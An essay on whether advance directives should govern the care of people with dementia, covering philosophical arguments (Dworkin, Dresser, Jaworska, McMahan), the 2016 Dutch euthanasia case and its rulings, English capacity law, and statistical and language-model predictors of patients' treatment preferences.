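Norman Cantor, who has written about his own possible dementia, does think this way. He says that living with it would be at odds with his "personal vision of dignity" whether or not he was content. He has worked on his personality and cares a great deal about how people will remember it, so Dresser can't easily answer him by saying that he has misjudged how much he would enjoy life with dementia. But as Carter reports, she also thinks that many people take life one day at a time and don't sharply separate their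 serious projects from what they enjoy. She is probably right that Cantor is unusual, and Dworkin tends to write as if everyone were like Cantor.

### What Margo can still do

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's framework but denies the fourth step, his claim that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests.

Jaworska thinks Dworkin fails to separate the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them in a complicated world. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still be devoted to her family, or believe she ought to help others, but forget things too quickly to arrange a visit or do anyone a favour. Her surrogate can make the arrangements for her. Jaworska thinks that as long as the woman can still value things, her present interests keep their authority over how people treat her.

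Valuing something is more than wanting it. In Carter's summary, people who value something think they are right to do so, connect it with their sense of their own worth, and think it matters apart from any experience it gives them. Someone can want a second pudding without thinking of it in any of these ways. Jaworska's threshold therefore excludes some patients, but it is much lower than Dworkin's.

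Suppose a woman valued her independence above everything else and signed a directive refusing treatment if she developed dementia. She now has dementia and no longer cares about independence, but she still loves her family and wants to be with them. Dworkin would follow the directive, while Jaworska would treat her.

Carter suggests that Dworkin's best reply is that only genuine values count. If Carter took a powerful hallucinogen and announced a new set of values, it would be odd to treat them as authentic, and Carter wouldn't want to live by them after the drug wore off. Perhaps dementia also produces values that aren't really the patient's own. Dworkin had similarly suggested in 1986 that choices that break radically with a patient's earlier values might be a sign that the patient has lost the capacity for autonomy.

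This reply would make it very hard for a patient to change her mind. A healthy banker who becomes a monk has also broken with his earlier values, but nobody takes this alone as proof that he can't run his life. Dementia also doesn't wear off like a drug, so Margo won't later want her old values back.

Still, it isn't clear that Jaworska's argument applies to Margo herself. Firlik saw that she enjoyed painting, but he may not have been able to tell whether she thought her painting mattered or simply liked holding the brush.

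Seana Shiffrin sets a lower threshold. She thinks a large part of the point of autonomy is to protect people's ability to control their own experience by making choices. Margo can presumably still choose between red and blue paint, and if so, she still has a will that deserves protection. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that patients keep some right to autonomy now because of the "sense of liberty" it gives them.

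A defender of Dworkin can grant that such choices matter and still think that choices expressing a person's values matter far more. That reply is plausible when the choice is about paint, but much harder to accept when the patient is begging to live, because she is then exercising her will about the life that the directive would end. Margo, however, may have no opinion about antibiotics, since she may not understand what they are for. Shiffrin's argument therefore seems stronger for a patient who pleads to live than for one who is merely happy.

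### Whether it is still Margo

Dworkin's argument also depends on Margo being the same person who signed the directive. He acknowledged that if identity doesn't survive dementia, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions about the rights of people with dementia.

Dresser argues this point using the psychological continuity account of identity, which holds that people continue to exist only as long as enough of their memories, character and other mental features persist. Severe dementia could break so many of these connections that the woman who signed the directive no longer exists. Someone else would then be living in her body, and the directive would be one woman's refusal of treatment on behalf of another.

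Dale answers that children change enormously between infancy and adolescence, yet we think of them as the same people. The comparison seems fair, since dementia also usually changes people gradually. Dresser's suggestion is also awkward for families. If the man in the chair by the window isn't Tomas, he never carried Ingrid around the flat at four in the morning, and she owes him no gratitude for it.

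Philosophers in this debate often use "person" for a being with fairly advanced mental abilities, such as reasoning and awareness of oneself over time. David DeGrazia points out that losing these abilities would end Margo's existence only if she is essentially a person. If she is essentially a simpler kind of conscious mind, she could stop being a person and still be Margo, much as she could stop being a painter.

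Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think the directive could have authority even if the original Margo is gone. If her successor is a person, they accept that nobody else may take over the successor's affairs. But if the successor isn't a person, they think the earlier Margo has "something like a property right" over what happens to the successor, similar to people's right to decide what happens to their corpses.

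Unlike a corpse, Margo's successor would lose her painting, her novel and every other pleasure she has, so the right to choose cremation doesn't obviously extend to choosing that loss for her. Jaworska's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the extension controversial.

Jeff McMahan, by contrast, is willing to say that the same individual survives, but he questions how much she should care about her past or future self. People normally have a special concern for their own past and future, which philosophers call prudential concern. It is why I dread my own operation next week in a way I don't dread yours. McMahan thinks this concern should weaken as psychological connections weaken. The woman who signed the directive would then have only slight prudential concern for the patient with severe dementia, and her interests would carry over to the patient only weakly.

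McMahan favours following the directive, although the previous point sounds like an argument for ignoring it. He thinks the woman's earlier interests should take priority because she was rational and autonomous when she held them, and because they belonged to the longer and more unified part of her life. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* calls his conclusions and Dworkin's "remarkably similar".

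McMahan's conclusion also depends on the doubtful claim that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in staying alive. Byers quotes his description of someone in late-stage dementia as "barely there at all". That may be true of some patients, but it poorly describes one of the happiest people Firlik had ever known.

DeGrazia replies to McMahan that a person can have stronger reason to care about her future self if she sees that future as a real part of her life story. But my reason to fear next year's toothache surely doesn't depend on how I tell my life story, just as including a stranger in that story wouldn't give me a reason to fear his toothache. The encyclopedia entry makes this objection in more general terms. Dworkin also most needs DeGrazia's reply to apply to people who sign directives like Margo's, but it may be least useful for them, because people who can't see themselves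 in a patient with dementia seem especially likely to sign one.

### Changing the details

Dworkin and McMahan would let Margo die, while Dresser would treat her. They don't always divide this way.

The encyclopedia entry describes a weaker wish, that of a woman who would rather die only because she doesn't want to complicate her relationships with relatives she doesn't much care for. Jaworska thinks the patient's substantial interest in staying alive should take priority. Dworkin's two arguments seem to lead to different conclusions here. The woman's wish is hardly central to the life she wanted, so beneficence no longer clearly favours following it. But on his view autonomy protects capricious choices as well as wise ones, so he would apparently have to respect the wish if she wrote it down.

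Jaworska goes further, arguing that a patient's vital interests can outweigh even a serious earlier wish about the shape of her life. She thinks a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well, whereas a patient who dies loses everything she has left. This seems right to me about most lives. Nobody thinks Iris Murdoch's novels are worse because she had Alzheimer's disease in her last years. Byers similarly questions whether dementia retroactively spoils what someone valued earlier. Cantor could reply that he isn't asking what other people would think of his life, but his concern for how they remember him makes that reply less convincing.

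Now suppose the wish was strong but the present pleasure is trivial. A man who refused meat on principle for fifty years develops dementia and starts taking sausages from his neighbour's plate. McMahan would side with the vegetarian, and Jaworska allows that he may be right when the present interest is this small. Shiffrin would presumably want to protect the man's choice, and Dresser would count his enjoyment in favour of letting him eat. (A tactful daughter could buy vegetarian sausages, but this only avoids the question.)

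If the patient is in constant distress and once refused treatment, almost everyone can agree to withhold it. It is harder to decide when a man wrote that he was a fighter and that doctors must never stop treating him, but he is now in severe pain and understands nothing except that people keep hurting him. Dworkin's argument seems to require the doctors to continue, while Dresser's could let them stop. Dworkin's view can therefore be harsh whether it requires treatment or rules it out, and it doesn't always favour death more than Dresser's does. Even Cantor, who wants people to be able to refuse food and water in advance, accepts a duty not to cause his future self pain, and describes how sedation could prevent it.

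Dresser doesn't think doctors should always prolong life either. In *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, a paper for the US President's Council on Bioethics, Dresser (2004) suggests looking at the benefits and burdens of treatment when patients have no clear directives. She thinks a family shouldn't be able to refuse oral antibiotics for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships. Major surgery or chemotherapy for a patient with moderate dementia is a much closer case, because the patient may not understand or remember why she feels so ill. Many people defend refusing a feeding tube for a patient who is barely conscious.

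### Replacing the conflict with authenticity

Carter argues that surrogates should ask what the patient would authentically prefer, rather than choose between autonomy and beneficence. To answer, they should consider both her past decisions and her current settled attitudes.

Dworkin also cares about authenticity, but Carter thinks he ties it too closely to a consistent life story. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a music career. Carter later realized the music was bad and gave up the idea. If living consistently means sticking to early plans, hardly anyone does it, and it isn't clear why anyone should want to. But if a life is consistent as long as we can trace how the person's values changed, Margo's happiness with dementia is just another change within a consistent life.

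Carter adapts the philosopher John Christman's alternative account, on which a preference is authentic if the person wouldn't feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on it in a range of circumstances. Margo can't reflect in this way, so someone else has to do it for her, using what she says, how she behaves and what she seems to enjoy. Firlik saw the same contentment on many occasions. Carter concludes that Margo would stand by her wish to keep living and would be more likely to disown the directive, so she should get the antibiotics.

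The answer depends on which Margo we imagine doing the reflecting. Carter rules out Margo as she was before the disease, since that Margo didn't know what living with dementia would be like. Carter thinks we should instead imagine Margo as she is now, but able to reflect. A New Jersey court used a similar idea in 1976, when it asked what a patient would choose if "miraculously lucid for an interval". Carter concedes that a lucid Margo might be horrified by her life, but sets this possibility aside because there is no evidence that Margo has any such worry now and she will never be free of dementia.

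I don't think this removes the conflict, because Dworkin and Carter would then disagree about which hypothetical Margo to consult. A Margo who could weigh her directive against her present life would have regained much of what dementia took from her, so she is as impossible as the healthy Margo whom Carter excludes.

Carter's method is more useful for working out which parts of a directive still apply. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation because she didn't want to live with dementia any longer than necessary, and because she didn't want her ribs broken for a small chance of survival. Her happiness counts against the first reason. But if she is as averse to pain and risk as ever, the second still stands, and Carter would follow the refusal. Likewise, a patient who refused an operation because it was likely to leave her incontinent should still be spared it, unless she has since had accidents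 and not seemed to mind.

Carter connects this with the idea that people are free when they aren't exposed to someone else's arbitrary will. A surrogate can interfere in a patient's life without dominating her, as long as he follows her own view of her interests. A directive helps protect her from a surrogate who would rather follow his own view.

If Ingrid used this method, she would need to know why Tomas refused major surgery. His brother had spent months in hospital, and Tomas dreaded the same. If he still panics whenever he wakes up in a strange bed, his refusal is as justified as when he made it. But if he refused only because he thought a life with dementia wouldn't be worth prolonging, she should consider how he spends his mornings by the window.

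## How law and clinical practice settle conflicts between past and present wishes

Ingrid could spend months working out why Tomas refused surgery, but doctors often have to act sooner, and a court may later decide whether they acted lawfully. The Dutch doctor who gave a lethal injection in 2016 worked in a nursing home in The Hague, and her patient was a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Over the next four years, five bodies ruled on what the doctor had done.

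Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands, but since 2002 a doctor who meets six conditions has been exempt from punishment. Three of them mattered most here: the patient's request must be voluntary and well considered, her suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor must carry out the procedure with due medical care. If the patient can no longer express her will, a directive she wrote while capable can replace the spoken request. The conditions then apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), but the law doesn't specify those changes.

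### What the patient wrote and what she said later

In her directive, quoted in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019), a woman with dementia stated that her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home and that she never wanted to live in one herself. She first signed a directive soon after doctors diagnosed her in 2012, asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still to some degree competent. In 2015 she changed the wording to ask for euthanasia "when I myself think the time is ripe", and she trusted that doctors would perform it "at my request" once her quality of life had become poor enough.

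She seems to have expected that she would still be able to ask. As she got worse, she often said at home that she wanted to die, and later added, "But not now." When her GP explained euthanasia to her again, she thought it was going too far. The GP mentioned that she might have to go into a nursing home, and she answered, "All right, maybe then."

She moved into the home seven weeks before her death. She cried, wandered the corridors day and night and hammered on the doors until her hands hurt. She said up to twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But several times when dying came up, she said, "Not now though, it's not that bad yet." Her husband asked the nursing home doctor to act on the directive, and two independent doctors agreed that the conditions were met.

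The doctor didn't tell the woman what was going to happen. She dissolved a sedative, Dormicum, in the woman's coffee and injected more 45 minutes later. When the doctor began to inject the drug that would put her into a coma, the woman sat up. Her family held her while the doctor quickly injected the rest. The doctor said afterwards that she hadn't taken the movement as a sign that the woman had changed her mind, and that what the woman expressed at that moment wasn't relevant because she lacked capacity.

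### Five rulings

One of the regional euthanasia review committees (RTE, from the Dutch), which check every reported case, ruled against the doctor. It accepted that the woman was suffering unbearably. But her directive could mean either that she wanted euthanasia once she needed a nursing home, or that she wanted to be able to ask for it when the time came. Because death is irreversible, the committee thought the doctor should have followed the second, narrower reading.

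The committee also objected to the procedure. The hidden sedative was meant to stop the woman resisting, and when she sat up, the doctor should have paused to consider why. In the committee's view, someone who can't decide about euthanasia may still be able to decide she doesn't want a needle in her arm. This seems right. Plenty of people flinch from needles, so her movement doesn't show that she was refusing to die, but it was a good reason to stop and find out.

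A regional disciplinary board then reprimanded the doctor. According to Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, she had told the board that she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said she didn't want euthanasia. The board thought she should at least have tried to discuss her plan with the patient. On appeal, the central board agreed but reduced the reprimand to a warning, largely because she had investigated the case thoroughly and consulted many people.

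Prosecutors charged the doctor with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder, but didn't ask for a punishment. The District Court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019. It read the directive alongside the patient's conversations with her doctors and family, and found it clear that she wanted euthanasia once she had to go into a nursing home. The court reasoned that if the directive had applied only while the patient could choose the moment herself, it would only have announced a later request. The court also found that the doctor had no legal duty to check the patient's wishes with her, because the patient could no longer understand the question.

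The court's argument about the directive is weaker than it looks. An announcement of a later request still has a use, because a GP who has read it knows to take that request seriously when it comes. The woman had also added the words about her own timing when she revised the document, and Buijsen points out that nobody ever established why.

The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020. The procurator general had brought the case "in the interest of the law", meaning to clarify the rules for others, so the decision had no legal effect on the doctor herself, as the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* explains. The judges also rejected the disciplinary boards' view that there was no room to interpret the directive. In an English summary, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) set out what a doctor has to do in such cases:

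1. Check that the patient asked in writing for euthanasia in the situation where advanced dementia leaves her unable to express her will.
2. Interpret the request using its wording and any other evidence of what she intended.
3. Look for anything she says or does that shows her condition isn't the one she had in mind.
4. Establish that she is suffering unbearably, which may be because of the dementia alone.
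5. Consult two independent doctors, not just one.

If the patient might behave unpredictably, a doctor may also sedate her beforehand. Later remarks such as "not now" count as evidence under the third step, but they don't automatically cancel the directive.

Because of the fourth step, Dutch law doesn't go as far as Dworkin's argument would. A doctor couldn't lawfully give Margo a lethal injection, however clear her directive, because she isn't suffering. Asscher and van de Vathorst disagree with the law. They think that someone who writes such a directive should already have considered that she might end up happy, and that doctors morally ought to follow it even if she does. That would be a lot to infer from a document like the one in this case, where it was disputed whether the woman meant to make the request herself.

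Buijsen criticizes the Supreme Court on two grounds. First, it never mentioned fundamental rights, although the European Convention on Human Rights protects both a person's choice about how to die and the lives of people who can't make that choice freely. Buijsen accepts that the court may have reached the best interpretation of the Act, but thinks it failed to show this. Second, Buijsen argues that the disciplinary boards exist to judge whether a doctor did her job well, and a doctor can do it badly without committing a crime. The second criticism seems stronger, because someone can believe that the doctor was not a murderer and still think she should have tried to talk to her patient.

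### Dutch guidance since the ruling

In November 2020 the review committees rewrote the parts of their code that deal with directives and dementia. Doctors no longer have to agree the time or manner of death with a patient who lacks capacity because of advanced dementia, since she wouldn't understand the discussion, and they can consider a sedative if they expect her to become disturbed, agitated or aggressive (DutchNews.nl, *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients*, 2020). The Dutch medical profession had long been stricter than the law, expecting some communication with the patient to be possible, but the doctors' association changed its position in 2021 (DutchNews.nl, *Doctors’ association changes euthanasia guidelines for ‘complex cases’*, 2021). The committees have updated their code twice since, most recently in January 2026.

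Not everyone accepted the changes. Before the criminal trial, 220 doctors had declared in newspaper advertisements that they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it. Bert Keizer, who had opposed what the doctor did, also opposed the new guidance, though he thought written rules would be useful for the few doctors willing to do this. DutchNews.nl's *Public prosecutor questions new euthanasia code for doctors* (2021) reports that prosecutors argued with the committees over whether the committees or the courts have the last word, and over how far doctors can go.

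The reason given for dropping the discussion is also questionable. A patient with severe dementia can't consent to euthanasia, but a doctor who tries to talk to her about dying may still learn whether she is frightened or wants to be left alone. The Supreme Court's third step depends on noticing things like this.

Euthanasia based on an earlier directive instead of a spoken request is rare in the Netherlands. According to incomplete figures cited in a document of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), 427 of the 9,958 euthanasia cases reported in 2024 involved dementia, and an earlier directive replaced a spoken request in six.

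Coers, Ronde and colleagues (2026), in *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, studied fourteen euthanasia requests based on written directives. Seven of the requests ended in euthanasia. Most of the doctors they interviewed didn't consider the directive enough by itself. They wanted the patient's written wishes, current statements and apparent feelings to agree. One team had agreed to stop at once if the patient resisted, while another doctor thought it more responsible to put a sedative in a patient's coffee than to hold the patient down.

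In one case the doctor refused, and the patient's wife remembered the remark "But he still dances". She described falls, bruises and nights of anguished shouting. Either could have been right, since he may have suffered at night and still enjoyed dancing during the day. The interviews took place between February and July 2020, before the committees changed their code, so we can't use them to judge how well the new guidance works. Only two of the seven patients who received euthanasia had completely lost capacity.

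### England's step-by-step procedure

English law forbids lethal injections like the one in The Hague, so conflicts there are usually about treatment or about where someone should live. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, Tomas's surgeon would go through roughly these steps:

1. Presume that Tomas has capacity.
2. Give him all practicable help to decide for himself. This might mean drawing the artery for him, making sure his hearing aid works and coming back in the morning, when he is less confused.
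3. Don't conclude that he lacks capacity just because his decision seems unwise.
4. Treat him as lacking capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, weigh it or communicate a decision.
5. If he lacks capacity, check for an advance refusal of this treatment. If it is valid and applies, follow it.
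6. Otherwise, act in his best interests, and consider whether there is a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose.

An advance refusal that meets the legal conditions binds doctors as much as a refusal made today by a patient with capacity. The person must have been at least eighteen and had capacity when making it. If the treatment could keep the person alive, the refusal must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if their life is at risk. People can use this process only to refuse treatment, so a written demand for an operation doesn't oblige anyone to perform it.

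If Tomas wrote "no major surgery" on a sheet of paper and nobody witnessed it, the refusal probably wouldn't bind his surgeon, because the operation might save his life. Even a properly witnessed refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances he didn't foresee would have affected his decision. He feared months in hospital, so a new operation that needs only a few days there might well be such a circumstance.

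If Margo's refusal of antibiotics had been properly signed and witnessed, it could bind her doctors even though she is happy. In this respect English law is closer to Dworkin than Dutch law is, although it allows much less in other ways. But her refusal would be invalid if she had since done something "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. She can formally withdraw it only while she has capacity, but the Act doesn't state that she must also have capacity when she acts inconsistently with it. Begging for treatment would be much more likely to count as clearly inconsistent than cheerful painting, which probably never could.

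If no refusal binds the doctors, they use the best-interests checklist. They have to consider whether Tomas might regain capacity, involve him as far as possible and consult people who care for him. They must also consider his past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything he wrote while capable, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced him. Ingrid has a right to be heard, but being his daughter doesn't entitle her to decide for him. She could decide for him if he had given her a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, but she would then have to follow the checklist too.

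The checklist does not rank past wishes above present ones, and judges have given great weight to both. In *Briggs v Briggs* (2016), the Court of Protection considered the case of a police officer who had been in a minimally conscious state since a road accident. The judge was satisfied that the officer would have refused to go on living like that, and allowed doctors to stop feeding him by tube. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness refused to have his infected leg amputated, although he would soon die without the operation. He lacked capacity, and his religious beliefs were connected to voices he heard. The judge met him and decided that forcing the operation on him was not in his best interests.

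These decisions make the English best-interests standard far more personal than the general goods described by the orthodox view. But neither man had said one thing while capable and clearly wanted the opposite later. When someone has, the judge considers the factors on the checklist and then has to choose between the earlier and later wishes without a rule for which should prevail.

### Support instead of best interests

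Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises, while mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention argued that states may never take away someone's legal capacity because they lack mental capacity. The fourth step of the English procedure is roughly the practice the committee wants to abolish.

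The state should help Tomas exercise his legal capacity instead of appointing someone to decide for him. He might choose a friend to explain letters from the hospital, or record in advance how he communicates and what he wants. If significant efforts still don't reveal what he wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of his will and preferences rather than their idea of his best interests.

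Critics reply that a man in a coma cannot make a decision, however much support he has. Someone else has to make it, and calling that person a supporter may only make it harder to see who holds the power and to challenge how they use it.

The committee's defenders can answer that the best interpretation standard is meant for such cases. Ingrid would look at what Tomas had said and valued, and at how he reacts to people and places now. This resembles substituted judgment, but it gives his present reactions a larger role and forbids her to overrule the result because she thinks something else would be better for him. The standard gives much less guidance about someone who has never been able to express a preference that anybody could interpret. It is hard to see how a decision for that person could avoid relying on some view of what is good for them.

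The approach also has trouble with Margo, whose wishes are clear but conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed separating a person's will, her deep and lasting commitments, from her preferences, what she is inclined to want now. If Margo's will takes priority, she may die as she asked in her directive. If her preferences do, she probably gets the antibiotics. The convention requires respect for both, so the conflict between her past and present wishes remains, now described as one between will and preferences. The committee's approach would give a clearer answer about the hidden sedative in The Hague, because hiding a sedative is very hard to describe as helping the woman express her will.

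### Self-binding directives, where capacity returns

Psychiatric patients sometimes write directives requesting treatment even if they later refuse it. Suppose Leila, who has bipolar disorder, gives away her savings whenever she becomes manic. While well, she writes that if she sleeps less than three hours a night for three nights and starts handing out money, her psychiatrist should admit her to hospital for up to three weeks, even if she objects. This is a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008.

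Leila's directive has two advantages over Margo's. Leila has been manic before, so she knows what it is like. She will also recover, and can then tell her psychiatrist that the admission was a mistake and rewrite the directive. Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness, who begged for blood while temporarily deranged, was in a similar position.

The hardest part is deciding when the directive takes effect. Leila wants help early, before she has given away much money, but she may still have capacity then because she can understand and weigh the decision well enough. Doctors would then be overriding a refusal they would have to respect if the treatment were for a heart condition. If they wait until she has clearly lost capacity, she may already have given away her savings.

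In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK who reported having the disorder. Some 82% endorsed the directives, and most of them said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Those who rejected the directives cited practical problems and human rights concerns, and some thought the wishes they had when unwell were also valid. The survey measured opinions of these directives, not whether people were glad afterwards that someone had enforced theirs.

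More evidence exists on how people without such a directive later view their involuntary admission. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2010), in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, interviewed patients in eleven European countries. After three months, between 46% and 86%, depending on the country, thought their admission had been right. People who had asked for admission in advance might approve more often, but that is only a guess until researchers interview enough of them after they have been admitted against their will and recovered.

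## Predicting what an incapacitated person would have chosen

Leila can tell her psychiatrist afterwards whether he did what she wanted, but most people who lose capacity at the end of life never can. If Tomas left no directive about his artery, Ingrid has to work out what he would have chosen, and she will probably never learn whether she was right.

Researchers test how well relatives predict a patient's choices by studying patients who can still make their own decisions. They describe an illness to the patient and ask whether he would want a particular treatment, then separately ask his wife or daughter what she thinks he would choose. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

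Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, point out that random guessing would get 50 out of 100 right. A score of 68 therefore looks poor for people who have often known the patient for decades, and it looks worse on questions where most people want the same thing. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 Swiss adults aged fifty and over whose partners also took part in the survey. Of these adults, 94.6% would want to forgo life-prolonging measures if an accident or stroke left them incapacitated and doctors thought recovery unlikely. Answering "forgo" for everybody would have been right about 95% of the time, while the partners didn't score above 81% on any question.

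This is slightly unfair to the partners, who could answer "don't know" to the treatment questions and got no credit for it. But more than 80% of them thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

Studies have found that talking with the patient beforehand doesn't make surrogates more accurate, perhaps because the conversations are too general. Tomas may have told Ingrid over dinner that he never wanted to be a burden, but she would still know very little about whether he'd want an operation on his artery. Relatives also tend to assume that the patient wants what they would want themselves. Doctors predict patients' choices even less accurately than relatives do, so handing them the decision wouldn't help.

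### How settled the patient's own answer is

It is harder to blame a daughter for wrongly predicting her father's answer if he might easily change it. For example, in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that 65.2% of older Swiss adults wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart, but only 9.3% correctly estimated how likely a seventy-year-old given CPR outside a hospital is to be discharged alive. Those who overestimated the chance of survival were more likely to want CPR. A daughter who knows the odds and predicts that her father would refuse might be marked wrong in the test, though he would agree with her once he heard the figures.

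*A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions* (Becker et al., 2025) compared two ways of discussing resuscitation with hospital patients. Doctors in one group used a checklist and a decision aid, and discussed the likely outcomes. With the usual discussion, 37.2% of patients chose not to have resuscitation. The fuller discussion raised that share by roughly 14 percentage points, so for some patients the choice depended on which discussion they had. Patients who had the fuller discussion were also less uncertain about their decision, which is some reason to think it brought them closer to what they wanted.

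### Two designs for a predictor

Wendler, who co-wrote the 2006 review, later proposed a patient preference predictor with the bioethicist Annette Rid. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion. A statistical model would then use this data to estimate what a particular incapacitated patient would want. An early version was about as accurate as surrogates, though it didn't use the patient's age.

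*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three possible uses that Rid and Wendler saw for the prediction. Ingrid and the surgeon could treat it as something to discuss, follow it unless Ingrid objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it went against her father's values.

Some philosophers objected that even if nine in ten men like Tomas would refuse the operation, their reasons aren't his. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a predictor based on the patient's own data. Rid and Wendler co-wrote the paper.

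The personalised version starts with a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of other people's writing. Developers would then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller collection of text by or about one person. For Tomas, this might include his emails, his medical records, transcripts of talks with his doctor and his answers to a questionnaire about treatment. He could also play a game in which he has to trade one outcome for another, such as a longer life for a more independent one. Developers could give his medical answers more weight than his shopping history by training the model on them more times.

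Ingrid could then ask this "digital psychological twin" whether he would want the operation. It would also estimate how strongly he would feel about it and how much say he would want her to have.

### How well the predictors have done

Georg Starke and colleagues built a simpler system of this kind, without a language model. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict only whether a person would want resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added personal preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

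That means about 29 wrong predictions in 100, only three fewer than the relatives in the 2006 review. The models apparently had a larger lead over the partners in Starke's own sample. In Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, the hosts recalled that partners were right around 58% of the time, or wrong in 42 cases out of 100, but also that a fair number of partners had said they didn't know. If those answers counted as errors, some of the models' lead came from always giving a prediction.

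A simpler method is to assume that everyone would want resuscitation. Meier and colleagues analysed 667 people from the same Swiss survey, of whom 63.3% wanted it, so this rule would be wrong for about 37 patients in 100. The best model would be wrong for about 29, seven or eight fewer, but its mistakes may be worse. If doctors resuscitate everyone, all their mistakes are unwanted resuscitations. Some of the model's mistakes would presumably be people who wanted resuscitation and whom doctors would leave to die. An accuracy rate gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which most families wouldn't do.

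The hosts also recalled that demographic facts such as age and sex predicted people's choices better than their stated values did. If so, this weakens the case for a personalised predictor, whose appeal is that it uses more than demographics.

Tests of language models have given mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted about 70% of the choices of 50 synthetic patients, whose answers came from a model of real cancer patients' choices. Giving GPT-4 more than ten sample answers from a patient hardly improved its predictions further. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language-model copies of real people predicted fewer than 60% of their choices in one experiment.

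*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing language models 20 of a person's answers to dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of the person's other answers. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 answers predicted about 82% of the other choices, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. This suggests that asking someone 20 good questions might be more useful than collecting all his emails. It doesn't refute the personalised predictor, though, because the language models were given examples in a prompt, not fine-tuned.

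A small test can make a predictor look much better than it is. Suppose an AI agent made one prediction for each of twelve patients and got ten right, an accuracy of 83%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 98%. A predictor no more accurate than the relatives in the 2006 review would get at least ten right about one time in five, by luck. Asking several questions per patient would give a more precise picture of those twelve people, but it wouldn't add any patients to the sample.

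### Nobody can check the answer

Testing a predictor on hypothetical cases can show whether it matches what capable people say, but not what Tomas would have said about his artery. Critics of the personalised predictor have asked how anyone could validate it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that certainty is impossible, since even a patient who recovers may have changed his mind because of the illness. But they reply that Ingrid's guess is just as hard to check, so we should ask which method does better on the tests we have. They also suggest comparing predictions with what people say shortly before they lose capacity.

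This is a good reply as far as it goes. But Earp and colleagues make the problem harder by wanting the predictor to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if he would refuse it. Suppose Tomas would refuse a drip only because he has a morbid fear of needles, though his deeper values might favour it. In the usual test, a predictor that chose the drip would be marked wrong because Tomas would have told the researchers no, so the test doesn't measure what Earp and colleagues want the predictor to do. The same problem arises with a man who wants resuscitation because he thinks it usually works. Testing predictors on people who have first discussed the likely outcomes, as in Becker's trial, would help with the second man but not much with Tomas.

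Earp and colleagues are encouraged by an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to build language-model agents that predicted each person's survey answers. The agents matched people's answers 85% as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues explain this, but at one point they describe the result as an accuracy of about 85%. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have matched only 68%. Relatives in the 2006 review were also 68% accurate, although survey answers and treatment choices may not be equally hard to predict.

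### Emails and jokes

Many people post a flattering version of their lives online, and several critics doubt that a model trained on those posts would learn what they really value. Earp and colleagues answer that developers could use interviews and medical records instead, and should respect a patient's wish to exclude his social media. They add that people can also misrepresent themselves when they plan their future care, for instance by sounding more religious or more devoted to their families than they are.

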